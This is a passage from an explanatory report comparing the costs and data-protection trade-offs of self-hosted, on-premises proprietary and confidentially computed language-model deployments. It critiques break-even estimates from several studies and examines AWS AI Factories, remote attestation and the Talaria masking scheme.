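A large provider can fix a flaw once for all its customers and keep staff on duty around the clock. The LMDeploy attack began at 03:35 UTC, when most European IT staff were asleep. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), an earlier version of Hou and colleagues' study, also contrasts central patching by large platforms with the inconsistent practices of the many small operators who host their own servers.

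Armed forces and intelligence agencies that already run isolated networks can probably protect a model and its data better than a provider can, because they have the staff and procedures for bringing updates into those networks. A large bank or hospital group with a round-the-clock security team probably can too. It already defends the records that the model would read, so an in-house model adds one machine to a protected network, while a hosted model creates a second place from which the same data could leak. Size is not essential. A lawyer who runs a small model on her own laptop with Ollama's default settings does not expose a server to outsiders, though she still has to protect the laptop.

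The organisations least likely to run a server securely are small firms and research groups that rent a cloud machine, install a model and open it to the internet so that colleagues can work from home. A business contract with zero data retention (ZDR) would probably keep their data safer. If a rule forbids outside hosting, they can keep the server on the office network and allow remote access only through a VPN. University services are better placed, but one that depends on a single person, as Blablador largely did at first, has nobody to install an urgent fix while that person is on holiday.

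## What it costs to own the hardware

Running a model in-house replaces per-token charges with a large upfront payment for hardware, followed by the cost of electricity and staff time. The break-even time is how long the hardware must run before it has cost less than a hosted service would have charged for the same work. Published estimates range from one day to nearly six years, because researchers make very different assumptions about the price of the hardware, how heavily it will be used and which hosted model it replaces.

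### The break-even formula

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, use the simplest version of the calculation. If the hardware costs H and its electricity costs E a month, owning it for t months costs H + E × t. A hosted service that charges A a month for the same work costs A × t. The two totals are equal when

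t = H ÷ (A − E)

Owning the hardware saves the monthly API bill it replaces, minus the cost of the electricity it uses. The hardware pays for itself once these savings add up to its purchase price, which never happens if the electricity costs as much as the avoided bill or more.

One of their examples is gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, running on two NVIDIA A100 graphics cards that cost $15,000 each. They compare it with GPT-5, which then cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

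1. The cards produce 220 tokens a second. Over 22 working days of eight hours, that is 139.4 million tokens a month.
2. Pan and colleagues count one-third of these as input and two-thirds as output. GPT-5 would charge $58 for the input and $929 for the output, or $987 in all.
3. Two cards drawing 400 watts each for 176 hours use 141 kilowatt-hours, which costs $21 at 15 cents each.
4. The hardware saves $966 a month, and $30,000 ÷ $966 is 31 months.

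Pan and colleagues say they assume 20 working days a month, but their token count implies 22. Using 20 days gives 34 months.

### Changing the assumptions

Most office uses of a model involve more input than output. Someone who asks about a contract or a log file sends thousands of tokens and gets back a few hundred. If two-thirds of the tokens are input, GPT-5's bill falls to $581 a month and the break-even time rises to 54 months. That estimate is somewhat too long, because a graphics card processes input faster than it generates output and could handle more tokens in the same hours.

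The number of tokens matters much more. A team that needs 10 million tokens a month would pay about $71 a month to use GPT-5. The two A100s would finish that work in under 13 hours and sit idle for the rest of the month. Even with free electricity, they would take 35 years to pay for themselves.

Pan and colleagues overlook this when they advise small firms that use less than 10 million tokens a month to buy a $2,000 RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. They promise break-even within three months, but the card would have to produce around 100 million tokens a month to achieve that. At 10 million, breaking even against GPT-5 takes about 29 months. They also suggest that in-house hardware becomes viable for large users from about 50 million tokens a month, but at that volume the two A100s would take more than seven years to break even. To do so within three years, they would need about 120 million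 tokens a month, or some 1,800 requests of 3,000 tokens every working day.

The formula also leaves out several costs:

- **The rest of the server.** Pan and colleagues count only the graphics cards. A hospital estimate by Zhang and colleagues, discussed below, puts a complete server with four A100s at $150,000, or $37,500 per card. At that rate the break-even time for two cards is six and a half years.
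- **Staff.** A mid-level security analyst in the United States costs an employer about $78 an hour, including benefits. Three hours a week of such a person's time would cost $1,014 a month, more than the hardware saves. A vendor that manages the machines would also charge for the work.
- **Cooling.** This adds little. If it raised the electricity bill by half, the two cards would cost $32 a month to run.

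Only the extra staff hours that local hardware requires belong in the comparison, because hosted models also need someone to manage accounts and contracts. Those extra hours can add up, as the growth of Blablador's team showed.

### The same sum at current prices

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, on 17 November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol kept its predecessor's prices (Stegmüller, *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*), which were $2 and $10 according to Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor. Yotta Labs also lists the small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. The table uses the same hardware, speed and 2025 hardware price as the example above.

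| Hosted model replaced | 139 million tokens a month, one-third input | 139 million, two-thirds input | 10 million, one-third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 prices | 31 months | 54 months | 36 years |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7 months | 12 months | Nearly 9 years |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 30 months | 48 months | 35 years |
| GPT-6 Luna | Over 80 years | Over 200 years | Over 1,000 years |

The Astra row makes ownership look better than it is, because a team that needs Astra could not replace it with gpt-oss-120B, a model from August 2025. A team whose work gpt-oss can handle could probably use Sol, and perhaps Luna, instead of Astra. For jobs that can wait, OpenAI halves Astra's price if the work is sent in batches, which lengthens the payback period from 7 months to 15. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, so the bill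 for a finished job may fall faster than the price per token.

Hosted prices also change after a buyer has paid for the hardware. Astra's predecessor, which OpenAI introduced at double the price of the previous flagship, cost $10 and $50 in September, 25% more than Astra costs now. Sol and Luna came out at half the price of the models they replaced. If Sol's price halved again after a year, the break-even time in the first column would rise from 30 months to 49.

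### Why the 2026 estimates disagree

In January 2026, Knoop and Holtmann's *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* reported that a small firm could run a model for $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, counting only electricity. When they add the price of the card, an RTX 5090 that handles 30 million tokens a day takes 292 days to break even against GPT-5 nano, a small hosted model. Their summary says "under four months", which against GPT-5 nano is true only of the $500 card they tested. At a million tokens a day, the RTX 5090 would need 24 years. Against Luna, with equal input and output, it would take about 224 days at 30 million tokens a day.

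Much of this advantage depends on keeping the card busy. In June, Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, rented H100 cards at $6.98 an hour and sent them requests at different rates, each with 512 tokens of input and 256 of output. A card costs the same each hour whether it answers one request a second or a hundred, so the cost per token falls as requests arrive faster. Batching makes this possible, since the card can work on many requests at once. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on one card:

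| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Typical wait for the first word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

The cheapest operating point is therefore too slow for a chatbot. Patil's headline range of $0.21 to $15.25 combines models that need one card with a model that needs two, but the cost of each model still varied by a factor of 17 to 36, depending on the model. Few organisations make enough calls to reach the lowest costs. Even the Dutch institution with 3.5 million calls a month averaged 1.35 a second.

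For models of the same size, Patil's figure of $7.60 per million tokens is about 5,000 times the $0.0015 in Knoop and Holtmann's January study. Most of the difference arises because Patil counts the rental of an H100, while the January study counts electricity for an RTX 5090. An hour of that rental costs about 190 times as much as an hour of that electricity. The rest comes from load, because Knoop and Holtmann's card was producing about 27 times as many tokens a second.

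Patil criticises Pan and colleagues for assuming that the hardware is always busy, but they also underestimated what it can do. Two H100s produced 4,454 tokens a second in Patil's tests with Mixtral 8x7B, which, like gpt-oss, uses only part of its parameters for each token. The H100 is faster than the A100, but not 20 times faster, so the 220 tokens a second in the 31-month example probably reflects little or no batching. A well-run server could do several times more work than Pan and colleagues allow for, though most organisations would give it much less to do.

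### One developer, 28 days

In July 2026, Peng, Lin and Lee of Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, published *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, which bases its comparison on real work instead of test requests. One of them spent 28 days programming with Claude Opus through Anthropic's Claude Code, then 28 days with the open-weight GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 on the company's own cluster through Opencode, a free coding agent.

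The Claude bill came to $8,785. The smallest part of the cluster that can run GLM-5.2 is four NVIDIA B200 cards, which rent for about $16 an hour in total. Reserving them around the clock for 28 days would cost $10,752. The developer's share would be $2,560 if charged only for a standard 160 working hours, but this saves money only if colleagues use the cards for much of the remaining 512 hours.

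Most of the difference between $8,785 and $2,560 comes from the number of tokens. A coding agent resends its whole conversation at every step, and Claude Code used 15.3 billion tokens, against 0.9 billion for Opencode. Anthropic charged the cached rate for 99.3% of Claude Code's input; without that discount, the bill would have been $77,059. At the same Claude prices, Opencode's tokens would have cost about $1,280, half the price of the shared cards. Buying access to GLM from its developer would have cost almost exactly the same sum, even without a discount for cached text.

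The shared cluster looked cheap because the agent running on it used far fewer tokens. Peng and colleagues did not try Claude with Opencode, so they cannot show whether that combination would have been as economical. A team with a large agent bill could test it before buying hardware.

### The card that could not break even

Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026) reached the most pessimistic result in October, in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*. They rented one A100 at $3.07 an hour, or $2,241 a month. The same money would buy 3.7 billion tokens from an API that charges $0.60 per million, or 14.9 billion from one that charges $0.15. They estimated that the card produces about 288 million tokens a month when it is 70% busy, and concluded that a single card could not compete on price.

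The output figure looks far too low. It implies about 156 tokens a second, yet in the same tests each of 200 simultaneous users received between 21 and 27 tokens a second. If the card was serving all of them at once, it was producing at least 4,000 tokens a second. At 70% use, that would be more than 7 billion tokens a month, which would make the card cheaper than the $0.60 API but not the $0.15 one.

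Olympio and colleagues are still right about most organisations, which do not have 200 people waiting for an answer at once, day and night. Theirs is also the only one of these estimates that always compares the cost of running a small open-weight model with the price of a small hosted one. Knoop and Holtmann include such comparisons, but they also compare a local model with Claude Opus 4.5, which few people would use for work that an 8-billion-parameter model can do. In that comparison, a $2,000 card pays for itself in four days.

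### Security alerts and hospital questions

Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, count the value of the work as well as the cost of the model. They consider a security team that receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which about 208 need an analyst. A correct answer from the model cuts an analyst's time on a task by a quarter, while a wrong one forces the analyst to start again.

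Their figures imply that analysts cost about $4,800 a day without a model. An accurate hosted model would save about $820 a day and cost about $110 in tokens. The most accurate self-hosted model would save about $630 a day, but it needs five H100s at $8 an hour each, or $960 a day, so it would lose money.

The result depends on the choice of model. Casoria and colleagues assume a 180-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token, without compression or batching, and they acknowledge that this overestimates the hardware needed. Stanford ran gpt-oss-120b on two H100s. If a model of that size were as accurate on security work, the cards would cost $384 a day and the team would come out about $240 ahead. Their card price is also high. They average the September 2026 list prices of the three largest cloud companies, while Peng and colleagues found the newer B200 for $3.70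 to $5.90 an hour in the summer.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for ownership in *From Overloaded to Guaranteed*, where they say a mid-sized hospital would pay $900,000 a year for work that a $150,000 server could do. The paper's introduction gives $1.5 million instead. Their calculation uses the prices of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but the models they tested on their own cards were small, with up to about 30 billion parameters. At Luna's prices the same tokens would cost about $42,000 a year, and the server would take three and a half years to pay for itself, not counting the cost of staff to run it.

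The hospital in this estimate is also improbably busy, sending 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day, or 648,000 a day. That would be about 2,000 a day for each of the 322 people who had registered for Magdeburg's chatbot. Doctors typing questions would not reach that volume, though a hospital that used a model to screen every record automatically might.

| Estimate | What counts as the in-house cost | How busy the hardware is | Hosted alternative |
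|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Cards and electricity | Fully, in working hours | Five leading models of 2025 |
| Knoop and Holtmann, January | Cards and electricity | 30 million tokens a day | Small models and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Patil, June | Rented cards | 1 to 200 requests a second | Leading models, output price only |
| Peng and colleagues, July | Rented cards, running costs and repair time | One developer's use | Claude Opus with caching |
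| Olympio and colleagues, October | One rented card | 70%, day and night | APIs at $0.15 and $0.60 |
| Casoria and colleagues, October | Rented cards and analysts' time | 1,000 alerts a day | Models at three levels of accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | One purchased server | 648,000 requests a day | GPT-4o |

An organisation that already uses a hosted model can avoid most of these disagreements by using its own monthly bill as A in the formula. The bill reflects its actual mix of input and output tokens, its cache discounts and its lower weekend use. It would still be uncertain whether an open-weight model could do the work as well.

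### What a weaker model costs

The best open-weight model in July 2026 was GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, GLM-5.2 solved 62.1% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. GLM-5.2 came out in June but scored below Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released in April, so by this measure open-weight models were at least two months behind.

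That probably understates the gap, because Peng and colleagues, who compiled these scores, left out Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, though the open-weight developers may have too. The comparison also uses a model that needs at least four B200 cards. An organisation with one or two smaller cards has to accept a much weaker model, as the log tests showed.

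A small gap in test scores can become a large one in use. In Peng and colleagues' study, 46% of the changes the developer made with Claude were repairs, compared with 75% with GLM. The two periods produced similar amounts of code, and the share of repairs was higher with GLM for small, medium and large changes. The comparison is limited because the only developer was an author who knew what the study was testing, and the two periods differed in the coding tool as well as the model. The cluster also ran a compressed version of GLM.

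The developer made 162 more repairs with GLM, and that time costs money. Peng and colleagues allow 15 minutes for each repair and $35 an hour for a senior engineer in Taiwan, which comes to about $1,420 over the 28 days. The shared cards saved $5,332 after running costs, so they were still cheaper overall. If each repair took half an hour, however, the saving would disappear once the developer's time cost more than $66 an hour, as it would in many countries.

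The developer could also send the hardest work to Claude and keep the rest in-house. Peng and colleagues estimated the savings by applying each model's repair rate to all 613 changes from both periods. Compared with using only Claude, keeping everything on GLM would cut the total cost by 35%, while sending the largest changes to Claude would cut it by 26% and require fewer repairs. Splitting the work does not help with code that must stay in-house unless the confidential parts are also the easy ones.

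For some work the open-weight model performs as well as the cloud-hosted one, as with the yes-or-no questions at Stanford. An organisation can measure any difference on its own tasks by giving both models a hundred examples with known answers and working out what the extra mistakes would cost to correct. The examples should contain nothing confidential, because testing the cloud-hosted model sends them outside the organisation.

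### Whether the project outlasts the hardware

The hardware breaks even after 30 months only if the work continues that long. Casoria and colleagues cite an S&P Global finding that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI projects in 2025, up from 17% the year before, and a Gartner survey in which 42% of organisations were piloting AI agents. Both firms sell research and advice to businesses deciding what to buy. Neither figure separates hosted from in-house projects, but a company that cancels an in-house project still owns the cards, whereas it could simply stop paying for a hosted service. If the two A100s replaced Sol at full load and the project ended after a year, they would have saved $12,000, and the company would have to sell them for $18,000 to avoid a loss.

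Spending figures are weak evidence of whether firms are moving work in-house. Zhang and colleagues cite the market-research firm IDC, which found that on-premises equipment made up 15.9% of the world's spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025. They take this as a sign of strong interest from industry. But one quarter's share does not show a trend, and the total includes the enormous sums that cloud companies spend on their own data centres, so a hospital buying its first server would barely affect it.

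### Putting a value on avoided risk

Many organisations would pay more to keep their data in-house, but it is hard to decide how much more. Nobody knows the chance of a leak, so multiplying it by the cost of a leak doesn't give a reliable answer. An organisation can instead divide the extra yearly cost of running the model in-house by the loss a leak would cause. The result is the minimum reduction in the yearly chance of a leak that would make self-hosting worth the money.

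Casoria and colleagues apply a similar calculation to the risk that an automated security system misses an attack. Using the average cost of an American data breach, $10.22 million, they find that full automation pays only if missed attacks lead to a breach less than about once in seven years.

A firm that needs 10 million tokens a month would pay about $13,200 a year more to buy and run the two A100s than to use Sol. The cards cost $10,000 a year spread over three years, and an hour a week of an administrator's time at $78 adds about $4,100. The firm would save $880 a year in API charges.

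| Loss if the data leaked | Reduction in yearly risk that would justify the cost |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 13 percentage points |
| $1 million | 1.3 points |
| $10 million | 0.13 points |

The large providers' record is so short that the yearly risk of theft could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 14%. A firm that would lose $100,000 in a theft could justify the server only if the risk were near the top of that range and its own server were almost perfectly safe. A firm that would lose $10 million could justify it if the server prevented about one leak every 800 years. Its managers don't have to agree on a probability, only on whether the server is likely to prevent more leaks than that. The calculation doesn't settle the decision if doubling or halving the estimated loss would change it.

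The reduction in risk is the provider's risk minus the risk of the firm's own server, so it can be negative if the server is badly maintained. A fair comparison also uses the safest hosted option the firm can get, such as a contract with zero data retention (ZDR), which may cost far less than a server. To justify self-hosting, reducing the risk that remains under that option then has to be worth $13,200 a year.

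If a rule forbids outside hosting, the organisation has to compare the cost of a server with the value of the work the model would do, as Casoria and colleagues do for security analysts, rather than with the price of a hosted service. If staff time costs $78 an hour, a server that costs $14,000 a year pays for itself if it saves the staff a combined three and a half hours a week.

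## Proprietary models on the customer's premises and encrypted processing

An organisation that wants to keep its data in-house has usually had to settle for an open-weight model, because the developers of the strongest models do not release their parameters. Two newer arrangements may remove that limit. A vendor can install and run a proprietary model on the customer's premises, or the customer can send its prompt to a remote machine whose hardware hides the text from the people who operate it.

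### Claude in the customer's own data centre

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has sold AI Factories since December 2025. An AI Factory is a set of AWS servers, storage and networking that AWS installs and operates in a data centre the customer owns or rents. On 2 December 2026 AWS added Anthropic's Claude, the first time customers could run Claude on their own premises, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) and Boero's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) report that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

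Customers use the models through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to several developers' models, so software already written for Bedrock needs little change. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as the standard choices, with the Fable models available only in a limited number of regions.

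Wheatley also reports that the Turkish bank Akbank already uses Claude in an AI Factory for customer support and risk management. Amazon, however, lists Akbank only among organisations "looking to bring Claude on-premises", together with the Brazilian legal-technology firm Forlex and the energy company Petrobras. Amazon's wording is probably more reliable, since a seller has good reason to mention a customer already using its product.

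The customer supplies the space, electricity and cooling for an AWS AI Factory. AWS estimates that installation takes three to six months, depending on the configuration and the supply of parts. This period starts when the customer hands over a finished data centre, so an organisation that still has to find enough power for a cluster of GPUs will wait longer. AWS sets the price for each customer after a joint assessment, so a customer cannot work out a break-even time without talking to AWS's sales staff. Several organisations can share one AI Factory using separate accounts. This might suit a country's government agencies better than buying one each.

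### What stays in the building

Suppose the company investigating the failed logins buys an AI Factory. The company's network connects directly to the AWS equipment in the same facility, so the log lines do not cross the public internet. GPUs on site process the prompt and return the answer. Anthropic has no access to the text, and neither Anthropic nor AWS trains on it.

An AI Factory is not air-gapped, however. It belongs to a parent Region, a group of AWS public cloud data centres in one part of the world. Administrators manage the AI Factory through the Region's website and API.

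| Material | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | GPUs in the customer's building |
| Files in the AI Factory's own storage | The customer's building |
| Administrators' commands and account settings | The parent Region |
| Anything a programmer saves in a regional service, such as ordinary Amazon S3 storage | The parent Region |

The last row describes the most likely source of an accidental leak. AWS offers a version of its S3 file storage that runs inside the AI Factory, but ordinary S3 runs in the Region, so a programmer who picks ordinary S3 by mistake sends the model's answers out of the building. AWS also gives customers access to CloudWatch, its logging service, which runs in the Region. A program that writes whole prompts there during debugging, much as DeepSeek's engineers copied users' chats into a log, would probably export them too.

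Organisations that need full isolation, such as the armed forces that Viggh and Tsagaratos wrote for, may not be able to get it from an AI Factory. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude on-premises* that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes a way to run one without any outside connection.

### Whether AWS can read the text

Only AWS staff may operate the machines, although the customer can ask for staff with a particular nationality or security clearance. AWS says that its Nitro System, the custom hardware and software beneath its servers, has no mechanism for staff to log in to a server or read its memory, a protection it calls Zero Operator Access. The newest version, Nitro v7, extends this protection to GPUs and to Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

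Cornelißen quotes The Register, a technology news site, which considers AWS's Zero Operator Access more attractive than zero data retention (ZDR) because ZDR is "a promise rather than a technical barrier". Cornelißen found no independent audit of Zero Operator Access, so customers also have to take AWS's word that the barrier works. They are still better off than with ordinary ZDR, because an employee who wanted to read a prompt would have to defeat the design of the hardware.

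AWS is an American company, and the CLOUD Act covers data that such a company controls, wherever it is stored. Cornelißen notes that the two companies' announcements do not address how far the Act applies to data that AWS cannot technically access. AWS could argue that it has nothing readable to hand over. Prosecutors could answer that AWS controls the machines because it operates them and writes their software, and they might ask a judge to make AWS change that software. AWS's argument looks stronger for past prompts than for future ones. Customers can keep the encryption keys for stored files outside AWS.

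Moving the machines on site also does little for a French ministry with particularly sensitive data. France's SecNumCloud qualification limits foreign ownership of the provider, and AWS would still be the provider if its servers were on the ministry's premises, so the ban would probably still apply.

The customer's contract is mainly with AWS. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says that AWS is the data processor for Claude on Bedrock, and AWS (2025) advertises that customers need no separate agreements with the models' developers. Anthropic's retention rule for Fable models also applies on Bedrock, so a customer that wants one of these models should ask AWS where it would keep any 30-day copy of the prompts.

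### The open-weight alternative

Cornelißen thinks that an AI Factory protects data from the provider much better than the cloud does, but does not ensure that the customer could carry on if the provider stopped. Anthropic could withdraw a model or change its terms, and the US government could ban exports. AWS and Anthropic decide which models each country gets, and neither has said that a customer may keep a copy of the parameters. An organisation worried about losing access needs an open-weight model, either on its own hardware or with a European host. Cornelißen gives the example of Hetzner, a German company that has just launched a service for running such models.

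| | Claude in an AI Factory | Open-weight model on the organisation's servers | Open-weight model at a European host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | The customer's building | The customer's building | The host's data centre |
| Who runs the machines | AWS | The customer | The host |
| Choice of models | Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable in some countries | Any open-weight model the hardware can hold | Whatever the host offers |
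| Who could end the service | AWS, Anthropic or the US government | Nobody outside, once the customer has a copy | The host, but the customer could run the same model elsewhere |

The option in the first column is probably the best of the three for a bank that mainly wants to keep its source code in the building, if it can afford the equipment. The models in the second column may be good enough for a government preparing for a dispute with Washington, and no foreign company could switch them off.

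### How hardware hides a prompt

Most organisations cannot house a GPU cluster, and confidential computing tries to give them similar protection on a machine in somebody else's data centre. On an ordinary server, the operator controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one machine among several customers, and can use it to read any customer's memory. Confidential computing blocks this in three steps:

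1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer inside the larger one. The processor creates an encryption key for it, and the key never leaves the chip.
2. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor, or anyone who copies the memory, gets only scrambled data.
3. The virtual machine opens an encrypted connection to the GPU. The GPU decrypts the data internally and stops the rest of the server from reading it.

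In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used AMD's version of this technology for the processor and NVIDIA's for the GPUs. They note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent out confidential machines with GPUs.

Encryption alone would not be enough, because the operator could start a virtual machine containing a program that copies every prompt. The customer needs to know which program is inside before sending anything. Remote attestation provides that check:

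1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The customer's computer sends a random number. The virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys, one public and one private. The processor puts the fingerprint, the random number and the public key into a report and signs it with a key tied to that chip.
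3. The customer's computer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent, so the operator cannot reuse an old report, and that the fingerprint belongs to software the customer trusts.
4. If everything matches, the customer's computer encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only that virtual machine holds the private key, so no other program can open the prompt.

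The GPU can produce a signed report of its own, which the customer's computer checks in the same way.

If the operator added one line to the program to save prompts, the fingerprint would change and the customer's computer would send nothing. However, a fingerprint only identifies a program and does not show that it is harmless. If the trusted version already logs prompts, every check will still succeed. Somebody therefore has to read the source code at the start and after each update, which is one reason OpenAI's Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems.

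Confidential computing does not prevent traffic analysis of encrypted answers or protect saved conversations from someone who takes over the customer's account.

### When the attacker owns the building

The scheme depends on the signing key inside the chip staying secret. An attacker who extracted that key could run an unprotected server, write a report containing the right fingerprint, and sign it. The customer's computer would accept the report and send its prompt to the attacker. The attacker could repeat this with other customers until the chip maker cancelled the key.

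Extracting a key, or attaching probes to the wires between the processor and its memory, generally requires physical access to the machine. Huang and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their system's protections and describe this as standard practice. The exclusion is reasonable if the concern is a remote hacker, but much less so if it is the cloud operator, who owns the building, employs the technicians and could take a server apart without anyone outside noticing.

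Confidential computing therefore protects a prompt well against remote intruders and curious administrators who have only software access. It protects less well against an operator willing to tamper with its own hardware, whether for its own purposes or because a government has ordered it to. Few commercial cloud providers would risk their reputation by doing this to read one firm's contracts, but a foreign ministry might reasonably worry about such tampering.

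Keeping the hardware on the customer's premises helps with this weakness, because the customer can control who enters the room, record who opens each cabinet and stay while technicians work. AWS technicians still have access to an AI Factory, but undetected tampering is harder there than in a distant data centre.

Protection can also raise the cost by preventing batching, on which the low costs in Patil's tests depended. Huang and colleagues tested three designs that give each customer a separate protected machine, and none could combine prompts from different customers. The wait for the first word of the answer therefore grew as prompts became longer. Losing the savings from batching could cost a provider more than encryption does. A provider could keep those savings by serving all its customers from one protected machine, but the customers would then depend on the software inside it to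 keep their prompts apart.

### Talaria splits the work

Huang and colleagues, who work mainly at Peking University and Tencent, designed Talaria to hide the customer's prompt from the provider and the provider's model parameters from the customer. Giving each customer a private copy of the model in a protected machine would take far too much memory. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, is too slow for large models.

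In each step of the model's calculation, Talaria runs the part that needs the parameters, mostly multiplication, on the provider's ordinary GPUs. The rest runs in a small, customer-controlled confidential virtual machine in the provider's cloud. The virtual machine adds random numbers, called a mask, to all the numbers it sends to the GPUs, then removes the mask's effect from the result.

A model represents each token as thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the provider's secret parameters turn any pair (a, b) into (2a, a + 3b), and the customer's token is (5, 7). The correct result is (10, 26).

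1. During setup, the virtual machine sends the GPU a public pair, (1, 2), and gets back (2, 7).
2. For this token, it picks a secret number, 4, and multiplies the public pair by it to get the mask (4, 8).
3. It adds the mask to the token and sends (9, 15). The GPU returns (18, 54).
4. It multiplies the setup result by the same secret number, which gives (8, 28), and subtracts that from (18, 54). The answer is (10, 26).

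The GPU never receives (5, 7), and the virtual machine never obtains the rule for the multiplication. A single public pair is not enough to work out the rule, since many different rules would turn (1, 2) into (2, 7).

Huang and colleagues tested Talaria against earlier attacks that try to reconstruct text from the numbers inside a model. They used four collections of text, including patient notes, and trained the attacks on 80% of each collection. The table gives the share of tokens that the strongest attack recovered, averaged over the four collections.

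| System | Tokens recovered from prompts | Tokens recovered from answers |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Cape, which adds noise to the text | About 85% | About 85% |
| SPD, which protects only the prompt | Not reported | 97.5% |
| Talaria | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Talaria gave the same answers as the unprotected model, whereas masking names or adding noise can make answers worse. Its protection worked in models of up to 70 billion parameters. With 1 to 32 customers, Talaria was also faster than the two other designs that used protected machines.

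The low recovery rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the provider knows the public pair. Every mask in the example is a multiple of that pair, (1, 2), so its second number is twice its first. The provider can cancel the mask by doubling the first masked number and subtracting the second, which gives 18 − 15 = 3. The customer's real numbers give the same result, 10 − 7 = 3, so the provider has learned an exact relationship between the token's real numbers.

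The same thing happens at full size. Talaria's public list must have fewer rows than a token has numbers, or the customer could calculate the parameters. Each missing row gives the provider one exact combination of the token's unmasked numbers. The provider also has the table that converts tokens into numbers, so it could work out these combinations for every token in the vocabulary and look for matches, which might recover most of the prompt. The attacks in the test are older than Talaria and weren't designed to cancel its mask.

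Huang and colleagues' proof that the prompt stays secret assumes that every number in the mask is random and independent of the others, which cannot be true of a mask built from a shorter list. A full-length list would fix this, but then only the restrictions on the software in the virtual machine would keep the parameters secret. A provider might accept that for a cheap model but not for its best one.

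Talaria also assumes that the provider follows the agreed procedure, even if it studies everything it receives. Huang and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that cheating would damage the provider's business. That argument does not cover a provider compelled by a court order.

### Which exposures remain

The three arrangements differ most in how they handle the four ways that sending data out can go wrong.

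| Exposure | Proprietary model in an AI Factory | Hosted model with confidential computing | Talaria as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from the provider | Mostly removed, but the customer's own network still needs defending | Removed for text in memory, but not for saved conversations | Reduced, unless the thief cancels the mask |
| Court order to the provider | Much reduced; the limits of American law are unsettled | Much reduced while the provider leaves hardware and software alone | Reduced only while the provider follows the procedure |
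| Retention or review by the provider | Removed for Anthropic; customers should check AWS's terms for Fable | Removed only if the checked software keeps no copies | Reduced, since the provider stores only masked numbers |
| Transfer that breaks a rule | Removed if the rule is about location, but not if it is about who operates the machines | Depends on whether the rule counts encrypted text as disclosure | Same as for confidential computing |

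Providers have a reason to limit what they offer in the third row. Anthropic and OpenAI both want to search prompts for signs of misuse, which they cannot do if nobody can read the text. A confidential service for their strongest models would probably have to run the search inside the protected machine. The customer could then verify which monitoring program was running, but would still have to accept being monitored.

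A hospital would still need a business associate agreement for a confidential-computing service, because HIPAA requires one even when the provider cannot read the records. In Europe, the data protection board objected in 2021 to cloud services that have to read the data, and a provider could argue that this doesn't apply to confidential computing because only the checked program reads it. A private contract may be stricter than these rules, so a law firm that has promised a client secrecy should ask the client before sending even an encrypted copy.
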